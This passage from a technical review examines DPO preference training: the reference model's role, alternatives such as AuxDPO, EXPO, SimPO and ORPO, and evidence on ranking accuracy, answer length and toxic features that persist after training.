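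Suppose people compare middle with worst 50 times and each of the other pairs five times. Most of the loss then comes from middle against worst, and DPO raises $\theta$. The table shows DPO's results for these counts and for ten comparisons of each pair, along with the results of AuxDPO, the fix that Gopalan and colleagues propose. Their DPO results match $\beta=1$, and the last row gives the RLHF optimum for $\beta=1$ and the true rewards.

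| Method and pair counts | $\theta$ | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly middle against worst | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| AuxDPO, either set of counts | −0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| RLHF optimum | −1.00 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

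With the unequal counts, DPO makes the best response the least probable and lowers the expected reward below the reference model's. IPO produces the same reversal but moves the policy less. Neither noisy votes nor poor optimisation can be the cause, because the calculation uses the true vote shares and the policy is the exact minimum of the loss.

The slope of the loss at $\theta=0$ moves DPO in the wrong direction whenever the number of middle–worst comparisons exceeds twice the number of best–middle comparisons plus about 1.65 times the number of best–worst comparisons. With five of each of the other pairs, 19 middle–worst comparisons are enough. Gopalan and colleagues' general analysis assumes a large $\beta$, but this threshold is the same for every $\beta$, and a smaller $\beta$ only makes the movement larger. At $\beta=0.1$, the unequal counts give middle a probability of 98% and best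 0.03%.

RLHF with the true rewards can't lower the expected reward in this way. The reference model is always an available policy and has a penalty of zero, so the optimum's expected reward minus its penalty must be at least the reference model's expected reward. But this guarantee depends on the reward model, as Gopalan and colleagues acknowledge. If the reward model had the same single degree of freedom and were trained on the same 60 comparisons, RLHF would end at $\theta=0.40$ too. RLHF's advantage in the example comes from a reward model that can express more than the policy can.

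The example also separates the error caused by a limited policy from errors that can look similar. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) distinguishes a limited set of reward functions from limited data and from preferences that no reward function can express. If 80% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A, the votes imply three reward differences that sum to 4.16 under the Bradley-Terry model. For any actual rewards, those differences sum to zero, so even an unlimited model can't fit the votes. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so the limited policy is the only cause of the error.

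### AuxDPO

AuxDPO gives each response an extra number, an offset $\delta$, which is added to its implicit reward during training. The loss on a pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(m_\theta-m_{\mathrm{ref}})+\delta(y_w)-\delta(y_l)\big)$$

With no restriction, the offsets could fit all the votes by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore allow only offsets that satisfy

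$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

where the gradient is with respect to the parameters. Such offsets represent changes in reward that would not move the best RLHF policy, at least for small steps from the reference model.

In the example, the constraint means that best and middle must have the same offset. The true rewards then split into two parts:

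$$(2,\,1,\,0)=(0.5,\,-0.5,\,0)+(1.5,\,1.5,\,0)$$

The policy can represent the part with 0.5 and −0.5, which corresponds to $\theta=-0.5$ at $\beta=1$. The offsets account for the rest, the advantage that best and middle share over worst. Together, the policy and the offsets fit every vote share exactly, so the pair counts no longer affect the result.

The method relies on a straight-line approximation near the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues show that this approximation is accurate when $\beta$ is large, but it is already rough at $\beta=1$. In the example, AuxDPO moves in the right direction but covers only half the distance to the RLHF optimum. Developers commonly use even smaller values of $\beta$, around 0.1.

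For their tests on language models, Gopalan and colleagues trained three small models, including Llama 3.1 8B, on UltraFeedback or on the benchmarks' own questions. They compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability. They did not run RLHF, so the tests can't show whether AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF solution.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO lowered its scores in some subjects. In history, its score fell from 38.1% to 32.6% with DPO but rose to 47.4% with AuxDPO. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro itself, the overall gap between DPO and AuxDPO was smaller, at 46.6% and 52.0%.

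Some of the improvement may come from answering in the expected format. The starting model scored 10.4% in chemistry, close to chance, and AuxDPO raised the score to 26.8% using general chat preferences. Those preferences are unlikely to have taught the model that much chemistry.

Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each network they trained. AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block or a small adapter within it, which fits the theory. It often did better when they trained more of the network too, which is harder to explain with the theory. The UltraFeedback release has about 340,000 pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama has more than 10,000 parameters for each response in them. With that many parameters, the gradients for different responses are almost certainly linearly independent, so the only offsets that satisfy the constraint on the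 training data are all zero, which makes AuxDPO the same as DPO.

The implementation avoids this by enforcing the constraint loosely within each batch and keeping the offsets away from zero. The gains may be real but probably have another cause. For example, the offsets might absorb part of a mistaken label that the network would otherwise have to fit. The method used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

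### Constrained policy sets

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) extend the argument from limited models to limited training in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*. Network capacity, early stopping, weight decay (a penalty that keeps parameters small), dropout and numerical precision all restrict which policies training can reach. Their theorem is that the best policy in the reachable set $\mathcal{S}$ under the RLHF objective can differ from the best one under the DPO loss.

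Their proof uses prompts with two responses each, a reference model that gives both a probability of one half, and $\beta=1$. The policy $\pi^*$ that matches the vote shares is then the unconstrained optimum for both methods. Apart from constants, the two losses are

$$\text{RLHF: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)\qquad\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Both reach zero at $\pi^*$, but they measure the distance from other policies differently.

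Suppose 99% of people prefer "yes" on one yes-or-no prompt and people split evenly on another. A network that can't tell the prompts apart must give "yes" the same probability on both. DPO's best compromise is the average of the vote shares, 74.5%. RLHF's is the average of their log-odds, which corresponds to 90.9%. If the network could give each prompt its own probability, both methods would match the votes exactly.

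The theorem shows only that the two optima can differ, not by how much or which one is better. It also applies less well to early stopping than to limited capacity. Hu and colleagues suggest treating a run of one epoch as a search over all the policies that a limited number of steps could reach. But a real run doesn't find the best policy in that set. Where it ends depends on the starting weights and the particular steps it takes.

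They tested the effect of weight decay with three responses and a target policy of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, adding the same penalty, $\alpha\lVert\pi_\theta\rVert^2$, to the RLHF and DPO losses. The two trained policies were almost identical with $\alpha=0$ and moved considerably further apart as $\alpha$ grew. This confirms the theorem but is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the penalty as written applies to the policy's probabilities rather than its parameters. Also, adding the same penalty to any two losses with the same minimum but different curvature would usually separate their solutions.

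*Common Learning Constraints Alter Interpretations of Direct Preference Optimization* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the effects of limited models and limited training. When each pair has only one label, the reference model no longer influences the policy at DPO's unconstrained minimum. Early stopping prevents the policy from reaching that minimum, but it also removes the guarantee that DPO matches RLHF. Hu and colleagues attribute the reference model's remaining influence in practice to such constraints.

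They accept that DPO often works well, but argue that its success needs an explanation based on how the loss behaves under constraints. They derive the same loss from a simple Gaussian model that they don't believe describes human preferences, to show how little a derivation may matter. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) gives a more serious alternative justification for DPO's log-ratio reward, one that doesn't start from the RLHF objective. Breaking the link with RLHF therefore removes one argument for DPO, but doesn't show that the method is bad.

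### The two interpolation criteria

Hu and colleagues also ask what the best policy should become at each extreme of the trade-off parameter. As the pull towards the reference model becomes very strong, the best policy should approach the reference model. They define two criteria that differ in what the best policy should become as the pull disappears.

Under the strong criterion, the policy approaches $\pi^*$, which produces responses in proportion to people's preferences. If 80% of people prefer A to B, $\pi^*$ makes A four times as probable as B. Under the weak criterion, the policy gives all its probability to the most preferred response.

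DPO meets the weak criterion as long as no vote is unanimous. In the pair-odds formula, the factor from the vote approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows and approaches infinity or zero as $\beta$ shrinks, unless people are evenly split. In the example where the reference odds of A against B are 1:12 and the vote is four to one, DPO reaches the target odds of 4:1 at $\beta\approx0.36$ and overshoots them at smaller $\beta$. IPO also meets the weak criterion, even with unanimous labels. Hu and colleagues prove that no loss in a broad family that includes DPO and IPO can meet the strong criterion.

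Hu and colleagues checked this with the three-response policy and a trade-off parameter of 0.00001. DPO, IPO and a version of DPO with a different distance measure all put nearly all the probability on the favourite. Training with their proposed loss gave the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

They acknowledge that whether the strong criterion is desirable depends on the task. Meeting it preserves variety, which is useful when several answers are good. But Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of people believe, which a model should know about but not repeat in half of its answers.

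The criterion also looks more reasonable with three responses than with the enormous number a language model can write. Suppose there are one good response and a million mediocre ones, and 99% of people prefer the good response to any given mediocre one. Under $\pi^*$, the good response is 99 times as probable as any single mediocre one, but its total probability is only about 0.01%. DPO avoids this problem if the reference model already gives the mediocre responses very low probabilities.

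### Preserving good behaviour

Hu and colleagues prove a related theorem about a reference model that is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Under mild conditions, any loss in the same family that improves the policy on the second group of prompts must also move it away from the ideal on the first.

This happens because DPO uses the votes to adjust the reference odds, even when those odds already match the votes. If the reference odds are 4:1 and people also prefer A by 4:1, DPO with $\beta=1$ changes the odds to 16:1. With $\beta=0.1$, it changes them to about 4 million to 1. The ranking stays correct, so the model loses variety but doesn't gain a new error like the one in Gopalan and colleagues' example.

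Their test used one good prompt and one bad prompt, with three possible responses each. On the good prompt, the reference model already matched the target probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On the bad prompt, the targets were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, but the reference model gave 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. As the pull toward the reference model weakened, the existing methods moved away from the target on the good prompt. The proposed loss stayed at the target there and improved the probabilities on the bad prompt over a wide range of settings.

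The bad prompt is especially hard for DPO. People like D and F equally, so the human odds are 1:1, and raising them to any power leaves them at 1:1. DPO's optimum therefore keeps D three times as probable as F at every value of $\beta$. Under DPO, a tie is no evidence against the reference model, whereas the proposed loss favors making the two responses equally probable.

### Explicit preference optimisation

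The 2024 paper calls its loss TYPO. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, rename it compositional EXPO and add a second version. The compositional loss separates learning from votes and staying near the reference model:

$$-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term uses only the policy margin, so its push on a pair stays at or above half strength until the policy ranks the pair correctly. The second trains the policy to imitate responses sampled from the reference model, with weight $\lambda$. The reference model affects the loss only through these samples, and its margins on the labelled pairs don't appear. Neither term comes from the RLHF solution, so the loss doesn't rely on an equivalence with RLHF that a constraint could break. A constraint can still keep training from reaching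 the loss's own optimum.

The regression version uses the reference margin again, but limits its effect:

$$\Big(\sigma(m_\theta)-\big[\lambda\,\sigma(m_{\mathrm{ref}})+(1-\lambda)\big]\Big)^2$$

On average over the votes, this sets the policy's preference for A over B to a weighted average of the reference model's preference and the human vote share. With $\lambda=0.2$, a four-to-one vote for A and a reference margin of −20, the target is 64% for A. This optimum ranks A above B, while DPO's optimum at $\beta=0.1$ still ranks B first.

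Training may not reach that optimum. The regression loss has a gradient proportional to $\sigma(m_\theta)(1-\sigma(m_\theta))$, which is about two billionths at a margin of −20. If training starts from the reference model and sums log-probabilities over whole responses, the pairs that most need correction contribute almost no gradient. Averaging over tokens would make the margins smaller and reduce the problem. The compositional version avoids this because its preference term has the largest gradient on badly ranked pairs.

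Hu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and on film reviews, and report that both versions of EXPO achieved higher win rates than DPO and IPO. On HH-RLHF, EXPO's responses were also slightly more varied. They also trained Llama-3-8B and measured its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. After a correction for length, the regression version of EXPO won 20.3% of comparisons, DPO 16.7% and IPO 13.3%. Without the correction, EXPO and DPO both won 14.6%.

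These results suggest that EXPO is competitive, but they don't show that preservation or interpolation caused the improvement, since the losses differ in several other ways. By its own account, the 2024 paper is mainly an analysis and has only one experiment on real preference data. The 2025 paper states that its AlpacaEval scores may not be comparable with earlier ones because it used smaller batches and the evaluation has changed. It also states that methods using fresh samples may sometimes do better, but argues that most such comparisons used DPO or similar losses.

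### Capacity and training time in large networks

The three-response examples prove that certain failures are possible, but they don't show how often a large network can't fit one pair without getting another wrong. Correcting one comparison can make another worse in a model with one parameter, but a network with billions of parameters usually has room to fit both when it trains on a few hundred thousand pairs. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, longer training corrected many rankings that were still wrong when the validation loss was lowest. Limited training is therefore a better explanation than limited capacity for wrong rankings that persist on the training pairs.

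Capacity could matter more for new prompts, where the network has to generalise from the comparisons it has seen. If most training pairs contrast a mediocre response with a bad one, the network may learn a change that favours mediocre responses over excellent ones, as in Gopalan and colleagues' example. This is plausible, but they varied the pair counts only in that example, so their experiments can't show whether the mix of comparisons has the same effect in language models.

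## Whether wrong rankings matter for what the trained model writes

The evidence that wrong rankings persist comes from comparing the probabilities of two fixed responses, usually written by people or by other language models. Users see only new text that the trained policy generates, and a policy can write good answers even when it ranks many pairs wrongly. Chen and colleagues, who argued that rankings rarely change, use ranking accuracy to study what the training does, and say they don't recommend it as a measure of model quality.

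### How ranking and writing can come apart

If a response has 200 tokens and each has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 1 in $10^{60}$, so in practice the policy will never write it. Both responses in a typical preference pair are about this unlikely, so which one is more probable matters to users only if the same ranking holds for similar responses that the policy does write.

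A policy can rank pairs wrongly and still usually write good responses, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. Suppose a prompt has one bad short reply, "I don't know", and a million good longer replies that differ only in wording. Before training, the policy gives the bad reply half of the probability and spreads the other half evenly over the good ones, so the bad reply is a million times as probable as any particular good one. Training cuts the bad reply's probability to 1%, which is still about 10,000 times that of any particular good reply. Ranking accuracy therefore stays at 0%, even though the policy now gives a good reply 99% of the time, up from half.

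In this example, the margin's change from −13.8 to −9.2 reflects the improvement better than the margin's sign does. Implicit-reward accuracy, which depends on that change, would be 100%. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implicit-reward accuracy, because text is sampled from the policy itself, not from its ratio to the reference model. That reason is good when each response in a pair represents only itself, but weak when the two represent different numbers of similar responses. Implicit-reward accuracy is also flawed, because it would still be 100% if training had cut the bad reply's probability only from 50% to 49%.

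A model could also learn to rank the preference data very well without producing high-quality text, as Chen and colleagues note. The four-word model keeps ranking its one training pair correctly as it drifts towards "yes yes yes". Likelihood displacement could cause the same problem in a real model. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that both responses in a pair eventually became less likely during DPO training of Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct.

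Rankings matter most directly for short answers. If a prompt allows only "yes" or "no", the policy will usually give the more probable answer. The same applies when software picks among fixed candidates by their probabilities. Chen and colleagues also worry about models that judge their own or other models' responses, where poor rankings could feed back into training. This concern is less certain, because a model acting as a judge usually writes a verdict, whose quality need not match the model's ranking accuracy.

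Their measurements of public models give a further reason for doubt, because ranking accuracy can reflect a model's quality on some data but mostly doesn't on common preference datasets. Llama 2 7B Chat is a far better writer than GPT-2, yet both ranked 40.2% of AlpacaFarm's validation pairs correctly, and they were almost level on the HH-RLHF test set. Correcting for length opens a gap of only two or three points. The gap is wider on another dataset, Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, where GPT-2 ranked 65.9% of pairs correctly and the Llama model ranked 75.4%.

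### Two tests on Pythia 2.8B

Comparisons between models don't show whether rankings and writing improve together within one training run. Chen and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF. They saved checkpoints during one epoch of DPO and had each write responses to 500 prompts from the training data. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred a checkpoint's response to the reference model's.

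Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because the loss on held-out pairs was still falling. A developer who tracked only the loss or only ranking accuracy would have kept training the model even as its writing got worse, as measured by win rate.

For the other test they changed the loss, multiplying the reference margin by a factor $\gamma$:

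$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-\gamma\,m_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model from the loss. The experiment covered nine models, trained with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and compared the best model at each value.

The factor $\gamma$ changes which pairs are weighted most heavily. Every run starts from the reference model, so a pair's weight at the first step is $\sigma(-\beta(1-\gamma)\,m_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model ranks one pair wrongly, with a margin of −30, and another correctly, with a margin of +30. At $\gamma=0$, the wrongly ranked pair has a weight of 0.95 and the correctly ranked pair 0.05. At $\gamma=1$, both have a weight of 0.5. At $\gamma=2$, the wrongly ranked pair has 0.05 and the correctly ranked pair 0.95, so training concentrates on pairs that the model already ranks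 correctly.

Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction from one model to the next when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, but not when the reference term was weaker. Chen and colleagues also plotted both measures against how far the weights had moved from their starting point and found a similar pattern. The measures moved together near the start, but further away, better rankings came with a lower win rate.

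This partly supports the safeguard view. The judge did not prefer the writing of the models with the best rankings, so the pull that preserves wrong rankings may also preserve something useful. But distance from the starting model may not be the cause. It grows with training time in the run with checkpoints and varies with the loss among the nine models, and training time or the loss could affect the writing in other ways.

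The tests are also small and cover one old model and one dataset. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four points in each direction, so small changes in the curves may be noise. Both measures are averages, so they can diverge even if a corrected ranking goes with a better answer on individual prompts.

### Varying beta on Mistral and Tulu

A sweep of $\beta$ on larger models showed the same kind of turning point. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Yixin Liu, Pengfei Liu and Arman Cohan ran DPO on two supervised models, one based on Mistral 7B and the other, Tulu 2 7B, based on Llama 2. They used about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt, and each pair contained the highest-scoring response and a random one of the other three.

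The table gives each model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score, in percent, and its ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B score | Mistral 7B ranking accuracy | Tulu 2 7B score | Tulu 2 7B ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
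| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate text | 68.0% |

Each reduction in $\beta$ weakens the pull toward the starting model, and both models then rank more pairs correctly. Their writing improves at first, then gets worse. When $\beta$ drops from 0.01 to 0.005, Mistral's ranking accuracy rises by almost ten points, but its writing score falls by nearly four. At 0.005, Tulu ranks more than two-thirds of the pairs correctly but can no longer write usable answers.

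Much of the improvement needed few corrected rankings. At $\beta=0.1$, Mistral's score nearly doubles, a gain about three-quarters as large as the biggest in the sweep, but the policy still ranks slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly. Models with equal ranking accuracy can also have opposite results. At $\beta=0.01$, both models rank 60.5% of pairs correctly, but Mistral gets its best score while Tulu scores below its starting model.

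Implicit-reward accuracy is no better an indicator of where the score peaks. For Mistral, it rises from 71.8% at $\beta=0.1$ to 76.6% at $\beta=0.005$, where the score has already fallen. For Tulu, it stays between 75% and 78% throughout, even for the policy that produces degenerate text.

The position of each peak is uncertain. Treating each of the roughly 800 comparisons as a simple win or loss gives a score near 15 a standard error of more than one point, so Mistral's results at $\beta$ values of 0.02 and 0.01 are indistinguishable. A smaller model, Qwen2 1.5B, scored 4.82 before DPO and between 4.75 and 5.89 at values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.005, a range too narrow to show a clear peak. It degenerated at 0.001. The best-supported findings are therefore the collapse at very small $\beta$ and the steady rise in ranking accuracy.

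In the sweep, lowering $\beta$ raised ranking accuracy but reduced quality. This does not show that correcting a wrong ranking harms the model. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull toward the reference model on every pair, including those the reference model ranks correctly, and the damage could come from any of them.

### Longer answers and the end-of-sequence token

The same experiments suggest that some of the damage comes from extreme changes in the probabilities of single tokens. Liu, Liu and Cohan compared each token's probability under the trained Mistral policies and under the reference model. For a small share of tokens, the probability had changed enormously, and that share grew as $\beta$ fell. Some log-probabilities had dropped by around 10 on average, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. The KL penalty in the original objective applies to whole responses, so it doesn't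 prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

The end-of-sequence token, which a model produces to finish its answer, lost the most probability of any common token. It lost more at smaller values of $\beta$, and the answers became longer.

This can improve rankings without improving content. Suppose that a policy stops at the end of each sentence with a probability of one half, and that people prefer a ten-sentence response to a two-sentence one. The stopping decisions alone make the long response 256 times less likely, a log-probability margin of −5.5. If training lowers the chance of stopping to 1%, that margin rises to −0.08. This removes almost all of the long response's disadvantage from length, although the policy has learned nothing about what makes an answer good. It also increases the average answer from 2 sentences to 100.

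Real policies don't go that far, but a comparison in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* fits the same explanation. Training the Mistral model with a pairwise loss that used only the policy margin, without a reference model, gave a higher ranking accuracy than the best DPO policy (69.7% against 60.5%) but a lower AlpacaEval 2 score (12.84 against 16.25). The resulting model's answers averaged 744.5 tokens, compared with 359.4 for DPO and 205 for the supervised model. Its probabilities for the end-of-sequence token also differed less between preferred and rejected responses than DPO's did, so it had learned less about when to stop.

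Ranking accuracy without length correction is therefore a risky target, because a policy can raise it just by becoming reluctant to finish.

### Features that survive training

Generated text also doesn't fully show what a policy has kept from its starting model, because a model may stop producing a kind of text in ordinary use and still have everything it needs to produce it. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) examines this for toxic language in GPT-2 Medium.

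Each neuron in GPT-2's layers has a key vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the model's internal state, and a value vector, which it adds to that state. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments from the internal state, then looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction as the classifier's vector. Several of them promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors during generation cut the average toxicity score on provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

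They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors and the model's other parameters hardly changed. The parameters before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together moved the internal state slightly away from the region where the toxic neurons respond strongly.

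Lee and colleagues tested this by multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that the neurons would respond again. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, with almost no effect on the model's general ability to predict text. Training had bypassed the toxic features without removing them. Lee and colleagues connect this result to earlier work in which as few as 100 fine-tuning examples undid a model's safety training.

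These toxic features survived even though the reference model almost certainly ranked most pairs correctly from the start. GPT-2 itself wrote the preferred continuations, choosing its most probable token at each step, while a separate method steered the rejected ones towards toxicity. DPO therefore had few rankings to correct, yet it halved the toxicity score. Measuring ranking accuracy would have revealed neither this improvement nor the surviving features.

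Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the work on GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each original model, they changed only the toxic neurons, setting them to their average activity after DPO. If quieter toxic neurons were the main cause of the improvement, this change should have reproduced most of it. It reproduced about 24% in GPT-2 and between 2.5% and 17% in the others.

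The rest came from slight changes across all the neurons in these blocks. A little over half of them moved the internal state away from toxicity and the others moved it closer, so the net reduction was small. When the researchers copied over only the changes from neurons that reduced toxicity, the toxicity score fell below DPO's in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in Llama and Gemma. Their measure treats toxicity as a single direction in the internal state. When they checked GPT-2 with three directions, many neurons reduced toxicity along one and increased it along another, so the division into helpful and harmful neurons is not very robust.

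The two papers agree on the main question. The value vectors of the newer models also kept a cosine similarity of 0.99, and Yang, Sondej and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "merely thinly masked". But for these models they infer this from how thinly the changes are spread. The direct demonstration comes from GPT-2, where a small edit brings the toxicity back.

Both groups suspect that the pull towards the reference model causes such small, scattered changes, but neither tested this by varying $\beta$ or removing the reference term. Lee and colleagues stopped training after about 6,000 pairs, and a run that short could leave the weights near their starting point under almost any loss. The starting weights may therefore explain the surviving features as well as the reference model does.

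*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares six training methods across three model architectures. PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, and SimPO largely preserved the geometry of the model's internal features. DPO and ORPO, another pairwise method, often rotated or weakened features, which made preferred and rejected responses harder to distinguish using the model's internal state. PPO and DPO normally use a reference model, while SimPO and ORPO do not, so these results also count against a simple link between the reference term and whether features stay intact. The effects varied with the architecture, and the paper concludes that any explanation has to include initialisation.

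Preference training may change presentation more than substance. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter that improves a model's preference score by strengthening or weakening interpretable features. The adapter relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, and less on features related to honesty. It is a stand-in for ordinary preference training, and DPO may use other features. If DPO behaves similarly, a policy could raise its win rate through better formatting and keep its starting model's factual errors. Win rate would then not reflect some of the errors that critics of DPO care about.

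### Evidence that would settle the question

Existing tests of whether ranking errors predict bad outputs compare averages, but the question is about individual prompts. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) tracks the policy margin of each pair while a model goes through several rounds of DPO with different preferences. The margin rose for some groups of pairs and fell for others in ways that did not appear in the average implicit reward or in implicit-reward accuracy. Answering the question would require both this kind of record and fresh responses to the same prompts.

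A researcher could sample, say, 20 responses to each prompt after training and check how often they repeat the fault that made the rejected response worse, such as a false claim or a missing refusal. They would then compare prompts whose ranking stayed wrong with prompts whose ranking became correct. The two groups would need similar response lengths, reference margins and rates of the same fault in the starting model. Otherwise, wrong rankings and bad answers could be correlated only because difficult prompts produce both.

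An experiment could test for causation by setting the reference margin to zero for a random half of the wrongly ranked pairs, with every run starting from the same weights. If correcting rankings matters, the policy should make fewer of the relevant mistakes on those prompts than on the other half. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, some of the benefit would spread to the untreated half, so a small difference would be hard to interpret. A clear difference would strongly support the critics. The responses in each pair should be equally long and differ in one checkable respect, so that the policy can't correct the ranking by writing longer answers.

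Features that survive training need a separate test, because a policy can rank every pair correctly and still have them. To find out whether the reference term keeps those features in place, researchers could train current models from the same weights, some with different values of $\beta$ and some without a reference model, and then repeat the seven-neuron edit on each.

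## Whether to keep, adjust, replace or remove the reference model

The reference model enters DPO's loss as one number per pair, its margin. Most proposals for changing its role therefore amount to choosing a different target $t$ in the same formula:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_\theta-t)\big)$$

A pair has half its full weight when the policy margin equals $t$, and the weight falls as the margin rises further. DPO sets $t$ to the reference margin, so when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, the target is also a wrong ranking. The table lists the alternatives. Its last column gives the odds of A to B at each rule's optimum in the three-response example, with $\beta=1$ and a four-to-one vote for A.

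| Choice | Target $t$ | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep (DPO) | $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | 1:3 |
| Remove | 0 | 4:1 |
| Replace | another model's margin | 4 times that model's odds |
| Clip | $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ or 0, whichever is larger | 3.1:1 |
| Add a margin | $m_{\mathrm{ref}}$ plus a positive amount | 56:1 at one published setting |

None of these choices changes the weights that training starts from. A policy trained without a reference term still begins as the supervised model and keeps whatever training doesn't change.

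### Removing the reference term

The simplest way to remove the reference model is to set $t=0$ and change nothing else. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Mistral 7B scored 12.84 with this loss and 16.25 with tuned DPO. Liu, Liu and Cohan also prove that the loss follows from an objective with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. The best policy under that objective gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, as DPO's best policy would if the reference model gave every response the same probability.

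The best $\beta$ for this loss was 100, compared with 0.01 for DPO. At 100, a pair with a policy margin of −0.1 has a weight of 0.99995 and a pair with a margin of +0.1 has a weight of 0.00005. The training signal therefore comes almost entirely from pairs that the policy currently ranks wrongly, and a pair has little effect once the policy ranks it correctly. That probably explains why this policy ranked more pairs correctly than DPO's but wrote answers twice as long, since the preferred responses are usually longer.

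Liu, Liu and Cohan also tried a reference model that isn't given the prompt. They used the supervised model's probability for each response on its own, so the target reflected only how likely the text is in general. This version scored 13.63, and its answers averaged 389 tokens, close to DPO's 359 and far below the 745 tokens without any reference. Much of the reference term's effect on length seems to come from this general discount for improbable text. The remaining 2.6-point gap to DPO suggests that the prompt-specific part also helps, although some of it could be noise.

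Published methods without a reference model add something in its place. SimPO judges each response by its geometric mean probability per token, $\bar\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, give a loss for it that is equivalent to

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\gamma\right)$$

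where $\gamma$ is a fixed target. If every token in both responses has a probability of one half, the two responses tie, however different their lengths. In DPO's terms, 29 extra tokens would have produced a margin of about −20. With $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.2$, which Pan and colleagues found best for one of their models, a pair keeps more than half its weight until the preferred response's average probability per token is about 1.6 times the rejected one's.

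ORPO adds imitation instead. In the same notation, its loss is

$$-\log\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{1-\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response. It discourages likelihood displacement because the loss rises when that response's probability falls. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the odds of the two responses.

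ORPO's advantage over DPO depends on how well the DPO baseline is tuned. ORPO's public leaderboard score of 14.7 is higher than the 13.42 of Zephyr, a DPO model trained at $\beta=0.1$, but lower than the 16.25 that Liu, Liu and Cohan reached with DPO at $\beta=0.01$. They didn't rerun ORPO, and the differences are small for a benchmark with about 800 prompts. Yang and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both methods, as DPO scored 25.09 and ORPO scored 17.29.

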